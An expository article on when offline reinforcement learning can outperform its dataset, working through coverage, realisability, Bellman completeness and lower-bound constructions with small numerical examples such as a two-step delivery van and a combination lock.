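# When offline reinforcement learning can and cannot outperform its dataset

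## What an offline learner has to work with, and what counts as beating the data

Offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, trains a computer to make decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, with the learner collecting new data by running the policy it is training. Researchers call this online interaction. An offline learner can't add to its dataset, and its policy is not run in the real environment until training has finished.

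Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the goal of offline learning as learning to act differently from, and presumably better than, the pattern of behaviour in the dataset. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, seems to claim the opposite, that without further interaction no algorithm can learn a policy that "outperforms the behaviours present in the dataset". Whether the two conflict depends on what "the behaviours" means, and a small numerical example shows the possible readings most easily.

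### A delivery in two steps

A van starts every trip at a warehouse, drives to a depot, and then goes on to a customer. The warehouse and the depot are the *states*, the situations in which someone has to choose a route. The routes out of each are the *actions*, and each action earns a numerical *reward*. From the warehouse, the ring road earns 3 and the high street earns 1. From the depot, the bridge earns 1, the tunnel 5 and a ferry 9. What an action earns and where it leads depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the van got there. A decision problem with this property is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

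A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *return* J(π) is the total reward it earns on average:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

E is the average over everything random, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the route "ring road, then tunnel" returns 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5. Because the van's trips are so short, we can keep γ at 1, which makes the return 8.

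Two drivers produced the records, making 50 trips each. Driver A always takes the ring road and the bridge, for a return of 4 per trip. Driver B always takes the high street and the tunnel, for a return of 6. Neither has ever tried the ferry. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset, so here it is the mixture of the two drivers. If the records leave out the drivers' names, a learner can recover only a policy that chooses the ring road or the high street with even odds, then independently chooses the bridge or the tunnel with even odds. The expected return of that policy is 2 + 3 = 5, which is also the average of 4 and 6.

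The *Q-function* Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. It obeys the *Bellman equation*, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of whatever π does next:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ Q^π(s′,a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π picks there. Under the coin flip, the ring road is worth 3 plus the average of 1 and 5 at the depot, so 6. The Q-function of the optimal policy, Q*, takes the best a′ in place of the average one. The best action at the depot is the ferry, so Q* rates the ring road at 3 + 9 = 12.

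| State and action | Q, behaviour policy | Q*, optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, ring road | 6 | 12 |
| Warehouse, high street | 4 | 10 |
| Depot, bridge | 1 | 1 |
| Depot, tunnel | 5 | 5 |
| Depot, ferry | 9 | 9 |

### The records, and who has nothing else to learn from

Instead of that table, the learner gets records of the form (state, action, reward, next state), such as (warehouse, ring road, 3, depot). The hundred trips give 200 records, 50 for each of the four actions the drivers used. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, follow a common simplification and treat such records as independent draws from one distribution, which ignores which records belong to the same trip. Che distinguishes between running a policy and keeping its complete trajectories (runs from start to finish) and drawing state-action pairs from some fixed distribution,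 which may include states the van could never reach by driving.

A delivery firm could try the ferry by sending somebody on it. But according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot cannot safely crash thousands of times, and a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments.

The treatment of septic shock, a collapse of blood pressure after infection, has every part of the van example. Doctors treat it with norepinephrine and often add a second drug, vasopressin, but when to add it is unsettled. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to *ABC'S of AI*, a critique for clinicians by Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), the state is a list of 14 variables about the patient, and the reward is −20 for a death and +1 for a cut in the norepinephrine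 dose. The behaviour policy is whatever the clinicians did. The review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy starts vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.37 in practice.

The study projects that the learned rule would have outperformed the clinicians, with an odds ratio for death of 0.81. That figure comes from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates one policy's return from data that another policy gathered. No patient was treated under the learned rule. Murray and colleagues point out that the records lack factors that influence both the treatment and the outcome, such as antibiotics and control of the infection's source. They also consider the projected benefit larger than earlier trials of the drug would suggest.

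Records from driving and robotics are messier. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses recordings of humans taking over from a driving model already on the road. Humans often intervene too late or needlessly, so the method shifts their recorded manoeuvres earlier, scores the results, and trains on the better ones. In simulations rebuilt from real scenes, the updated model succeeded more often overall than both the deployed model and a model that directly imitated the takeovers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, train robot arms on tasks such as restocking groceries. The state is the robot's observation plus a written instruction, and the reward is 1 if the attempt ends in success and 0 otherwise. They consider offline data alone insufficient for deployment and add new experience from a fleet of 16 robots.

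### How much of a policy the data cover

The van's records contain plenty about the tunnel and nothing about the ferry. *Coverage* puts a number on this. Let d^π(s,a) be the share of its decisions that policy π spends on action a in state s, and let d^D(s,a) be the share of the records that show the same pair. Then

C_π = the largest value of d^π(s,a) / d^D(s,a) over all states and actions,

with the convention that a positive number divided by zero is infinite. The coin-flip behaviour policy has C_π = 1, since it matches the data exactly. The route "ring road, then tunnel" spends half its decisions on each of two pairs, and each pair makes up a quarter of the records, so its C_π is 2. Any route over the ferry has an infinite C_π.

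The size of C_π matters, as well as whether it is finite. Jiang and Xie show that, under assumptions about the learner's model discussed below, the error in estimating J(π) from n records shrinks in proportion to √(C_π/n). A policy with C_π = 8 therefore needs four times as many records as one with C_π = 2 for the same guarantee.

Coverage in this sense applies to single steps, which is a much weaker requirement than coverage of whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie illustrate the difference with a problem that has one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy picks each action with probability 1/2 at every step. Over twenty steps, a recorded trajectory has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the policy that always picks the first action. But half of the recorded steps contain that action, so C_π is only 2.

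*Single-policy coverage* means that C_π is reasonably small for one good policy. *All-policy coverage* means that it is small for every candidate policy. The van data provide single-policy coverage for "ring road, then tunnel", but they don't provide all-policy coverage because of the ferry. In some problems, no dataset can provide all-policy coverage. If each decision leads to states that no other path visits, like the branches of a tree, the largest C_π grows exponentially with the number of decisions, however one gathers the data.

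### What the learner's model can express

With a warehouse and a depot one can write the Q-function out as a table. With camera images or patient records one cannot, so the learner picks from a *function class*, for example all the Q-functions that a neural network of a certain shape can represent. *Value realisability* is the assumption that the true Q-function lies in that class. It matters whose Q-function, and there are three grades:

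- the behaviour policy's, which for the van means that the class contains the middle column of the table;
- the optimal policy's, which means that it contains the right-hand column;
- every policy's, which means that it contains a suitable table for each possible way of driving. If a policy earns v on average at the depot, the table must rate the ring road at 3 + v and the high street at 1 + v, for every v from 1 to 9.

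The third grade implies the other two. Neither of those implies the other.

Realisability sounds like all one could ask of a model, and in ordinary prediction problems it nearly is. Reinforcement learning has an extra difficulty, because nobody hands the learner the true Q-values as targets. A standard method, fitted Q-iteration, begins with some guess f and improves it by applying the Bellman update

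(Tf)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ the largest f(s′,a′) over all a′ ],

estimated from the records. It then fits a function from the class to the result, and repeats. If Tf lies outside the class, the fit will be off, and as Che notes, more data does not cure that kind of error. *Bellman completeness* rules the problem out by assuming that one step of the Bellman update, applied to any function in the class, gives a function still in the class. (There is a version for a single policy π, in which the update averages over π's actions instead of taking the largest value.)

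A class can be realisable without being complete. For example, a class containing only Q*, the right-hand column of the table, and a second table that is zero everywhere is realisable because it contains the true optimal Q-function. It is not complete, because the update turns the zeros into 3 and 1 at the warehouse and 1, 5 and 9 at the depot, and the class does not contain the resulting table.

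Before the zero table was added, the class contained only Q* and was complete, since the update leaves Q* unchanged. Enlarging a class can therefore destroy completeness, and Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a single extra function is enough. Adding functions cannot destroy realisability, because a function already in the class stays there. Completeness, however, requires the update of every member to be in the class, so each added function brings a new requirement. Jiang and Xie call the assumption "non-monotone", and it means that the usual response to a poor fit, using a bigger model, can make completeness fail.

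Adding more functions can sometimes restore completeness. Adding the missing table to the van's class makes the class of three complete again, because that table's update is Q*. Jiang and Xie describe a general version of this method, which needs a list of candidate environments that includes the true one. The method adds the update of every function under every candidate, and repeats this about as many times as the problem has steps.

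### Four yardsticks

The performance of a dataset could mean at least four things, and in the van example they come out as four different numbers.

| Yardstick | In the van example | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour policy's average return | Drivers A and B in equal parts | 5 |
| The best recorded trajectory | Any of Driver B's trips | 6 |
| The best policy the data cover | Ring road, then tunnel | 8 |
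| The optimal policy | Ring road, then ferry | 12 |

Most people would first compare a learned policy with the average return in the dataset, and *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a normalised version of that average to measure dataset quality. Hospitals also care about this comparison. Steier (2026) writes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, at a stated level of confidence, that it improves on the status quo.

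The best recorded trajectory can have a much higher return than the average. *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats datasets with a few excellent runs among many poor ones as especially promising for training. The best trajectory is an unreliable benchmark, though, because one good run may be luck. If the tunnel paid 0 or 10 with equal probability, Driver B's best trip would return 11, while the driver's policy would still average 6.

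No driver took the ring road and then the tunnel, but the records cover both steps. Joining steps from different recorded trajectories into a sequence that none of them contains is called stitching. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the best policy among those the data cover well as the natural target when coverage is incomplete, because a learner can only hope to compete with such policies. What counts as "well" is partly a matter of judgement, since a policy with C_π = 1,000 is technically covered but may still be out of reach with 200 records.

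*On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) defines the boundary precisely by constructing a second MDP, in which any action outside the data's support has a value of minus the number of steps left. The optimal policy in this second MDP is the best one the data support, and the gap between its value and the true optimum is a loss the learner cannot avoid. For the van, this loss is 12 − 8 = 4.

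Che's tutorial uses three standards of comparison in turn: the behaviours in the dataset, the best policy contained in it, and a policy "comparable to the behaviour policy". The claim that offline learning cannot outperform its data therefore needs a separate version for each. Every version is about what a learner can guarantee, because a learner that guessed the ferry would earn 12 by luck.

If the benchmark is the average, the claim is that no learner can be sure of more than 5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states a conditional version, that no algorithm can guarantee anything better than the behaviour policy if the optimal policy's coverage number is infinite. The van data meet that condition because of the ferry. If the benchmark is the best recorded trajectory, the claim is weaker and caps the guarantee at 6. If it is the best covered policy, the cap is 8,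 which leaves room to beat both drivers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) uses this last version when it limits the learner to the best policy for the MDP that the dataset defines, rather than for the real one.

When the benchmark is the optimal policy, no learner can do better than 12 by definition, so the claim becomes that the learner cannot be sure of reaching 12. The van can reach 12 only by taking a ferry that appears in none of the 200 records. Levine and colleagues say that when a dataset lacks the high-reward parts of a problem, it may be impossible to discover them.

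## Why data from one policy leaves the returns of other policies open

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Levine and colleagues, describes offline learning as answering "what if" questions about what would have happened had somebody acted differently. According to Che, having a function class that contains every policy's Q-function is not enough to answer them. Che writes that knowing the return of one policy "does not provide any information about the return of another policy", and concludes from this that no algorithm can outperform its dataset.

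1. The records depend only on how the environment responds to the actions that the behaviour policy took.
2. Two environments can respond identically to all of those actions and differently to the rest. They then produce the same records with the same probabilities.
3. The learner's function class can contain the true Q-functions of both environments, so realisability holds whichever of them is real.
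4. The best policy in one environment can be a bad policy in the other.
5. The learner receives the same data either way, so it chooses the same policy either way, and in at least one environment that policy falls short.

### Two worlds with identical records

The smallest example has one state, two actions and one decision. The behaviour policy always takes action a, which gives a reward of 0.5. Action b gives a reward of 1 in one possible environment and 0 in another. In both, every record shows action a with a reward of 0.5, so the learner cannot tell the environments apart, however many records it receives.

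Let p be the probability that the learner chooses b, taking into account any randomness in its algorithm. The records are the same in both worlds, so p is too. Compared with the optimal policy, the learner loses 0.5 × (1 − p) if b pays 1 and 0.5 × p if b pays 0. These losses add up to 0.5, so one of them must be at least 0.25. Choosing b with probability 0.5 makes both losses exactly 0.25.

| Learner's choice | Return if b pays 1 | Return if b pays 0 | Larger loss against the optimum |
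|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always b | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fair coin | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The learner's function class needs only two functions here. One assigns 0.5 to a and 1 to b, and the other assigns 0.5 to a and 0 to b. With a single decision, the Q-function of every policy is the true reward function, which the class contains, so the class satisfies all three grades of realisability. It is also Bellman complete, because the Bellman update turns any function into the true reward function.

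The best choice depends on the criterion, even in a problem this small. The coin minimises the worst-case loss relative to the optimum, but in the bad world it earns only 0.25, half of what the behaviour policy earns. A learner that must never do worse than the behaviour policy has to choose a every time, which guarantees it a return of 0.5 and no more.

A prior belief can justify choosing b despite the worst case. Someone who thinks, before looking at the records, that b pays 1 with probability 0.7 should choose b and expect 0.7. The records are equally likely in both worlds, so by Bayes' rule the probability is still 0.7 afterwards, and any expected gain comes entirely from the prior belief.

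*Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) contains a similar pair of worlds, for logs of several agents acting together. In the logs of both games, player 1 always takes the same action and averages 0.4. The untried action would average 0.50 in one game and 0.55 in the other. The logs have the same distribution at every sample size, so any test for telling the games apart errs at least half the time in one of them. But the untried action beats 0.4 in both, so a learner that knew these were the only two possible games would switch to it and gain at least 0.10 without finding out which game it was in. Improvement can therefore be possible even when the logs don't determine an action's return. To rule it out, the possible environments must also favor different actions, which is why the argument needs its fourth step.

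Much therefore depends on which environments count as possible. *On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats a function class as a restriction on these environments. The learner commits to an algorithm, and an adversary then picks the worst environment consistent with the class and the other assumptions, so a class helps only by ruling environments out. In the two-action example, a class containing only the function with b at 1 would settle the question, but adding the second function makes the bad world possible again. The paper also shows that a limit proved for a learner given a list of complete candidate environments applies to any function class that can be built from that list. Even full descriptions of both worlds would not help in the example, because the learner still could not tell which one it was in.

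In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), missing data of this kind counts as only a "trivial failure mode", the result of an adversarial choice of data. That seems fair as a judgement on the mathematics. The obvious remedy is to gather data that leave nothing out. (Even data that cover the optimal policy can be too little, as Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove with a class of four functions.)

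### Paths that random data almost never take

A behaviour policy that gives every action some probability will eventually record every path, but "eventually" can be a very long time.

Consider a binary tree with 20 levels of decisions. At each level a policy goes left or right, and after the last decision it arrives at one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. One leaf pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. The behaviour policy decides by coin toss, and the dataset holds 100,000 of its trajectories. The chance that all of them miss the good leaf is

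(1 − 1/1,048,576)^100,000 ≈ 0.91.

The trajectories in the dataset reach about 95,000 different leaves, 9% of the total. It would take about 3.1 million trajectories to have a 95% chance of recording the good leaf at least once.

The data give an accurate estimate of the behaviour policy's return. That return is about 0.000001, so a dataset with only zero rewards gives an estimate of 0, which is off by only that amount. The optimal policy's return is 1, but the data probably miss the good leaf, in which case they give no way to tell the path to it from about 950,000 other untried paths.

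*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives another example of an estimate that is accurate but not useful. A chain of 50 states leads to a goal, and two of the three actions in each state lead away from it. A policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the policy would raise its return, is zero. Kakade and Langford note that zero is a quite accurate estimate of the gradient's size but contains no information about its direction.

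Part of the tree's difficulty is not specific to offline learning. *Information-Theoretic Considerations* proves a lower bound on a tree with |A| branches at every node and H levels, where each leaf gives a reward of 1 half the time, except for one leaf that gives it slightly more often. Even though the function classes satisfy both realisability and Bellman completeness, any learner needs a number of samples proportional to |A|^H because there are so many leaves, even if it can choose where to explore. Measuring how much harder learning is without exploration therefore requires a problem that is easy for a learner that can explore.

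A combination lock is such a problem. Suppose it has 20 stages, each with one right action and one wrong one. The right action leads to the next stage, and the wrong one leads to a dead end, where the agent stays until the attempt ends. Opening the lock gives a reward of 1. The lock has 21 states, including the dead end, compared with the tree's two million. An active learner opens it in at most 21 attempts, because every failure reveals the right action at one more stage.

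A random trajectory has the same one-in-a-million chance of opening the lock as of finding the good leaf. Among 100,000 random trajectories, the longest run typically gets through about 17 stages, so the data contain most of the combination but no information about the last two or three digits.

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of the lock to prove a general bound. Let A be the number of actions, S the number of states and H the number of steps in an episode. Suppose someone has to fix the behaviour policy in advance, without knowing the environment. To come within ε of the optimal return with probability 1 − δ, a learner then needs, up to a constant, at least

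A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

episodes in the worst environment of that size. The smaller of S − 1 and H appears in the exponent because it limits how long a lock the environment can hide. With few states there are few digits to guess, and with few steps there is no time to enter many.

If the learner can draw any state and action it likes, Xiao and colleagues put the requirement at about S · A · H³ / ε² samples, leaving out logarithms. For a lock with 50 stages, that is about 13 million before the factor 1/ε², compared with about 10¹⁵ for data collected by a policy. The gap arises because independent draws can start the learner at stage 50, whereas a policy has to get through the first 49 stages. But Xiao and colleagues consider independent draws realistic only where there is a simulator, and real logs come from somebody following a policy.

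Real logs are also far from uniform, which increases the amount of data needed. Xiao and colleagues prove that uniformly random behaviour is the best choice for an unknown environment. For any other behaviour policy, the factor A at each stage becomes one divided by the probability of the policy's rarest action. A policy that takes one action 90% of the time and the other 10% contributes a factor of 10 per stage instead of 2, so a 20-stage lock needs around 10²⁰ episodes instead of a million. If the rarest action has probability zero, the factor is infinite, as with the untried b.

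Their result on what they call warm starts is the most relevant to outperforming a dataset. Even when the behaviour policy is good, earning 0.95 where the optimal policy earns 1, halving the shortfall still takes exponentially many episodes in the worst case. The bound therefore applies to beating the behaviour policy's average by a few hundredths, as well as to reaching the optimum.

Their bound is for the worst environment, and most environments are not combination locks. Xiao and colleagues also show that a simple method, which estimates the transition probabilities from the data and plans with the estimates, nearly matches the bound, so the problem is tractable when either the number of states or the number of steps is small. When both are large, a general guarantee is impossible without further assumptions about the environment or the data. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds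 for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar separation between offline and online learning for Q-functions that are linear in given features.

### What the behaviour policy's Q-function does reveal

Che's sentence concerns a policy's return, which is a single number, but a dataset usually contains much more. For instance, the van's records determine the return of taking the ring road and then the tunnel, a route neither driver tried, because both drivers pass through the same depot. Importance sampling ignores such shared states and estimates a policy's return by reweighting whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie describe how its error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when an environment has a single state.

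How much, then, does one policy's Q-function determine about another policy's return? Kakade and Langford give an exact answer. Write π_b for the behaviour policy and V(s) for the average of its Q-values in state s, weighted by how often it takes each action there. The *advantage* of an action is

A(s,a) = Q^{π_b}(s,a) − V(s),

the gain from taking a once and then going back to π_b, compared with following π_b all along. For any policy π,

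J(π) − J(π_b) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A(s,a) ],

where the states and actions inside the average are the ones that π visits, with later visits discounted. This is the *performance difference identity*.

To prove this, we follow π for one trajectory and compute r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), the reward plus the change in value, at each step t. On average, this equals the advantage of the action π took. When we multiply each term by γ^t and add them up, every V cancels except V(s_0), which leaves the trajectory's return minus V(s_0). The average of this difference is J(π) − J(π_b).

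The formula can be checked on the van example. Trips have two steps and no discounting, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) becomes 2, and the formula reduces to adding the advantages along the route. Under the coin-flip behaviour policy, the warehouse has a value of 5 and the depot 3, so the ring road has an advantage of 6 − 5 = 1 and the tunnel 5 − 3 = 2. The route that uses both should return 3 more than the behaviour policy's 5, and it does return 8.

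The Q-function of one policy contains information about the returns of others. A policy that never takes an action with a negative advantage under π_b has a return at least as high as π_b's, whatever states it reaches. The obvious way to get such a policy is to pick the action with the highest Q-value under π_b in every state, which is the idea behind one-step improvement.

The Q-function does not give how often π visits each state, and many comparisons between policies depend on this. Suppose a policy has an advantage of 2 over π_b in state X and −1 in state Y. If it spends half its time in each state, it averages 0.5 more per step than π_b. If it has the same advantages but spends nine tenths of its time in Y, it averages 0.7 less.

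In the binary tree, going the right way at the first decision has an advantage of only 2⁻²⁰, because the random policy will almost certainly take a wrong turn later. The advantage doubles with every level and reaches 1/2 at the last decision. Along the optimal path, these advantages add up to almost exactly 1, which is the true gain over the random policy. But the random policy reaches the right node at each level half as often as at the level before. Weighted by how often the random policy visits each node, the twenty advantages contribute 2⁻²⁰ each and total about 0.00002, so the optimal policy appears to be almost no improvement.

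Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch", and they bound the damage. Suppose no policy has an average advantage over the current one greater than ε, measured at the states the current policy visits. Then the current policy's return is within

ε/(1 − γ) · (the largest ratio of the optimal policy's state visits to the current policy's)

of the optimum. The ratio is the same kind of quantity as the coverage number C_π, taken over states alone. In the tree it is about half a million, so the bound allows for a large shortfall even though ε is tiny.

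One can also turn the identity round. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses a version that averages over the states visited by π_b, which the data do reveal:

J(π) − J(π_b) = the sum over steps of E_{s from π_b} [ Σ_a (π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)) · Q^π(s,a) ].

This form doesn't need the visit frequencies of π, but it uses the Q-function of π instead of that of π_b. For the van's ring road and tunnel, it gives 1 at the warehouse and 2 at the depot, for the same total of 3. Both forms need information about π that Q^{π_b} doesn't contain. Records of single steps can provide it wherever they cover what π does, because we can then work out where π goes and what it earns. For the ferry, they provide neither the advantage nor Q^π, so the two-world argument applies in full.

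### When the function class ties actions together

Che claims that realisability "alone" does not carry over from one policy to another. The word "alone" matters because some function classes do connect the two.

Go back to actions a and b, and suppose now that the reward is linear in a known feature of the action, such as the size of a dose. Action a has feature 1 and b has feature 2. The class contains every function of the form

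r = θ × feature,

for any number θ. The records show that a pays 0.5, so θ = 0.5 and b must pay 1. The learner can choose b with confidence, double the behaviour policy's return and beat every recorded trajectory, without a single record of b.

The data determine the unrecorded values if no two functions in the class agree on everything recorded but disagree elsewhere. With one feature and one unknown coefficient, two functions can't differ in this way. The records are therefore enough even though this class is infinite, while the class that left the learner stuck had only two functions. If the actions have separate features instead, with a as (1, 0) and b as (0, 1), the class is still linear, but the records of a determine only the first coefficient. For the same reason, Xiao and colleagues' bound also holds when the values of every policy are linear in the given features. In a small problem,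 each state can always have its own feature, which makes every value function linear, but the features then don't link the value of one state to that of another.

For linear classes, the general condition is that the recorded feature vectors point in all the directions the class uses, which Che calls feature coverage. Feature coverage and realisability together are enough for ordinary prediction, and so for a single decision, but not for problems with many steps, because there the learner has to build its estimates on other estimates and the errors can multiply from one step to the next.

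A weaker link between the observed and unobserved cases gives a range for a policy's return instead of a single number. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) assumes only that the average reward is smooth, meaning that it can't change faster than some known rate between neighbouring cases. From this it derives upper and lower limits on the return of a policy that acts where there are no data. In two partly simulated examples, the limits were informative and tighter than the data would allow without smoothness.

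If the reward in the two-action example can change by at most 0.2 per unit of the feature, b's reward is between 0.3 and 0.7. The width of the range has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, but the learner still can't be sure that b beats a. With one state, and smoothness as the only assumption, it can never be sure, because the lowest reward an untried action might have is always some recorded reward minus an allowance for distance, which can't exceed the best recorded reward. But if the dataset records a high reward for b in a similar state, smoothness may guarantee that b beats a in this one.

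A neural network also links its estimates for different actions, in a way that nobody chose explicitly. Training on records of a fixes the network's output at a. Its output at b depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure, so a second network could fit the same records equally well and give a different output at b. Choosing b because of either network's output relies on that network extrapolating correctly from a to b.

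The linear model also relied on an assumption, since its conclusion that b gives a reward of 1 holds only if rewards are proportional to the feature. We can state that assumption, and could test it with records of a third action. The assumption behind a network's estimates is harder to state. A network that has learned something true about doses or roads may still rate an untried one correctly, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies generalisation beyond the data as the main bottleneck for current offline methods.

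Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes a bad choice more likely. Suppose action a gives a reward of 0.5 and ten untried actions each give 0.4. Suppose also that the network's estimates for the ten are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates then averages about 0.71 and exceeds 0.5 about 97% of the time. The learner therefore nearly always chooses an action worth 0.4 over one worth 0.5, although none of the individual estimates is biased. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the need to estimate the value of unseen actions the central danger of learning offline.

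Kakade and Langford bound how much value a learner can lose by acting on approximate values. If the estimate of the current policy's value is off by at most ε in every state, then acting greedily on it (picking the action that looks best) lowers the value of any state by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 allows a drop of up to 0.18. The bound depends on the largest error in any state, including states the data never reach, and data from one policy can't limit that error.

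## Proofs that realisability is not enough even with broad coverage

In the examples so far, the data lacked something, such as the ferry or the last digits of a lock. Suppose instead that C_π is small for every policy and that the learner's function class contains the true Q-function. The learner's target, the best policy the data cover, is now the optimal policy. In ordinary prediction, these conditions would be enough to learn from a moderate number of records. Chen and Jiang conjectured in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that they are not enough in reinforcement learning, and a proof followed two years later.

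### Fitting a target that moves with the guess

Fitted Q-iteration computes each round's targets from its previous estimate, which is known as bootstrapping. An error in one estimate enters the next round's targets and is not guaranteed to shrink over successive rounds. Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which the procedure diverges despite infinite data, exact minimisation and a one-parameter function class that contains the true function.

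A small example has two states, A and B, with one action each and no rewards anywhere. A leads to B, and B leads back to itself. The class gives A the value θ and B the value 2θ, for any number θ. The true values are zero, so θ = 0 is exactly right. Half the records start in A and half in B, and γ is 0.9. Since both states lead to B, the target is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ for each of them. The new parameter θ′ minimises

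(θ′ − 1.8θ)² + (2θ′ − 1.8θ)²,

which gives θ′ = 1.08θ. Every round therefore takes the estimate 8% further from the truth. A learner that starts at θ = 1 has reached about 2,200 after a hundred rounds, and more records would not change that. The class is realisable but not Bellman complete, because the target gives A and B equal values and no member of the class except zero does.

One could give up iterating and look directly for the function that comes closest to satisfying the Bellman equation. Write T^π for the Bellman update that averages over π's actions. The aim is then to make the *Bellman error*, f − T^π f, as small as possible. But T^π f averages over all possible next states, and each record shows only one of them. Jiang and Xie write out what happens if a learner ignores this and squares the gap in each record:

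average of (f(s,a) − r − γ·f(s′,π))² = average of (f − T^π f)² + average variance of the target r + γ·f(s′,π),

where f(s′,π) is f's average over the actions π takes in s′. Ordinary regression has a variance term too, but there it is noise in the labels and is the same for every candidate function. Here it depends on f, so the learner favours functions that give all next states similar values.

For example, let state s lead to u or v with equal probability, where u gives a reward of 1 and v gives 0, with no discounting. The true values of s, u and v are 0.5, 1 and 0. A wrong candidate assigns 0.5 to all three. Suppose 80% of the records start in s and 10% in each of the others. The true function is off by 0.5 on every record from s, so its average squared gap is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The wrong function fits s perfectly and is off by 0.5 at u and v, so its average is only 0.05, and the learner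 picks it even with infinite data.

This is the *double-sampling problem*, named after a remedy Baird proposed in 1995, which is to draw two independent next states from the same state and action and multiply the two gaps. The product averages to the squared Bellman error. A simulator can produce both draws, but a log contains a second one only when the same state turns up again, which hardly ever happens when there are many states. In an environment without randomness, the variance is zero and the problem disappears. Foster and colleagues point out that minimising the Bellman error then works with only realisability and coverage of every policy.

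The usual correction for random environments estimates the variance term by finding the function in the class that best fits the target, and subtracts it. The correction is exact only if the class contains T^π f for every candidate f, which is Bellman completeness again. Under that assumption, Jiang and Xie's √(C_π/n) bound on the error in estimating J(π) reads in full, up to a constant,

V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C_π · ln(|F|/δ) / n ),

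where V_max is the largest possible return, |F| the number of functions in the class, n the number of records and δ the probability that the bound fails. (Completeness is enough when the data cover every policy, but not when they cover only one good one, as the 2026 lower bound by Liu and colleagues establishes.)

So far this concerns particular algorithms. A cleverer one might still manage with realisability and coverage alone.

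### Linear values and errors that grow with every step

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear in d known features and that the data spread evenly over all d feature directions, which is the best feature coverage possible. They prove that even then, any algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to (d/2)^H to estimate a policy's return to within a constant, where H is the number of steps.

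In an example with d = 8 and H = 20, each of the 20 levels has four ordinary states and one special state, for a total of only 100 states, with two actions in each. The dataset covers the ordinary states evenly and never includes a special one. The feature vector of the special state is half the sum of the vectors that the four ordinary states have under their first action. The four ordinary states have equal values, so linearity makes the special state worth twice as much as any one of them. The first action in an ordinary state earns nothing and leads to the special state of the next level, so each special state is worth twice as much as the one in the next level. Over 20 levels, the value doubles 20 times.

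The only nonzero rewards in the dataset come from the last level, where the ordinary states give rewards of +1 or −1. Their average reward is 0 in the first world and 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, in the second. An episode starting in the first special state returns 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. To tell the worlds apart, the learner has to distinguish a fair coin from one with a bias of about a millionth, which takes on the order of 4²⁰ tosses, or about 10¹².

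Adding one decision at the start turns this into a problem of choosing a policy. One action gives a certain reward of 0.5, and the other enters the 20 levels. With fewer than about 10¹² samples, the learner can't tell whether entering would gain or lose 0.5. Unlike in the example with the untried action b, the function class here does relate the missing states to the recorded ones, but it multiplies every estimation error by a million.

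The obstacle weakens if the policy's features stay close to those in the data. Wang and colleagues' bound on the squared error of least-squares evaluation contains the product C₁ × C₂ × … × C_H, where C_h measures how far the policy's features at step h exceed what the data cover. Over 20 steps, this product is about 6.7 if each factor is 1.1 and about a million if each is 2. They also note that completeness for the policy being evaluated avoids this growth in error.

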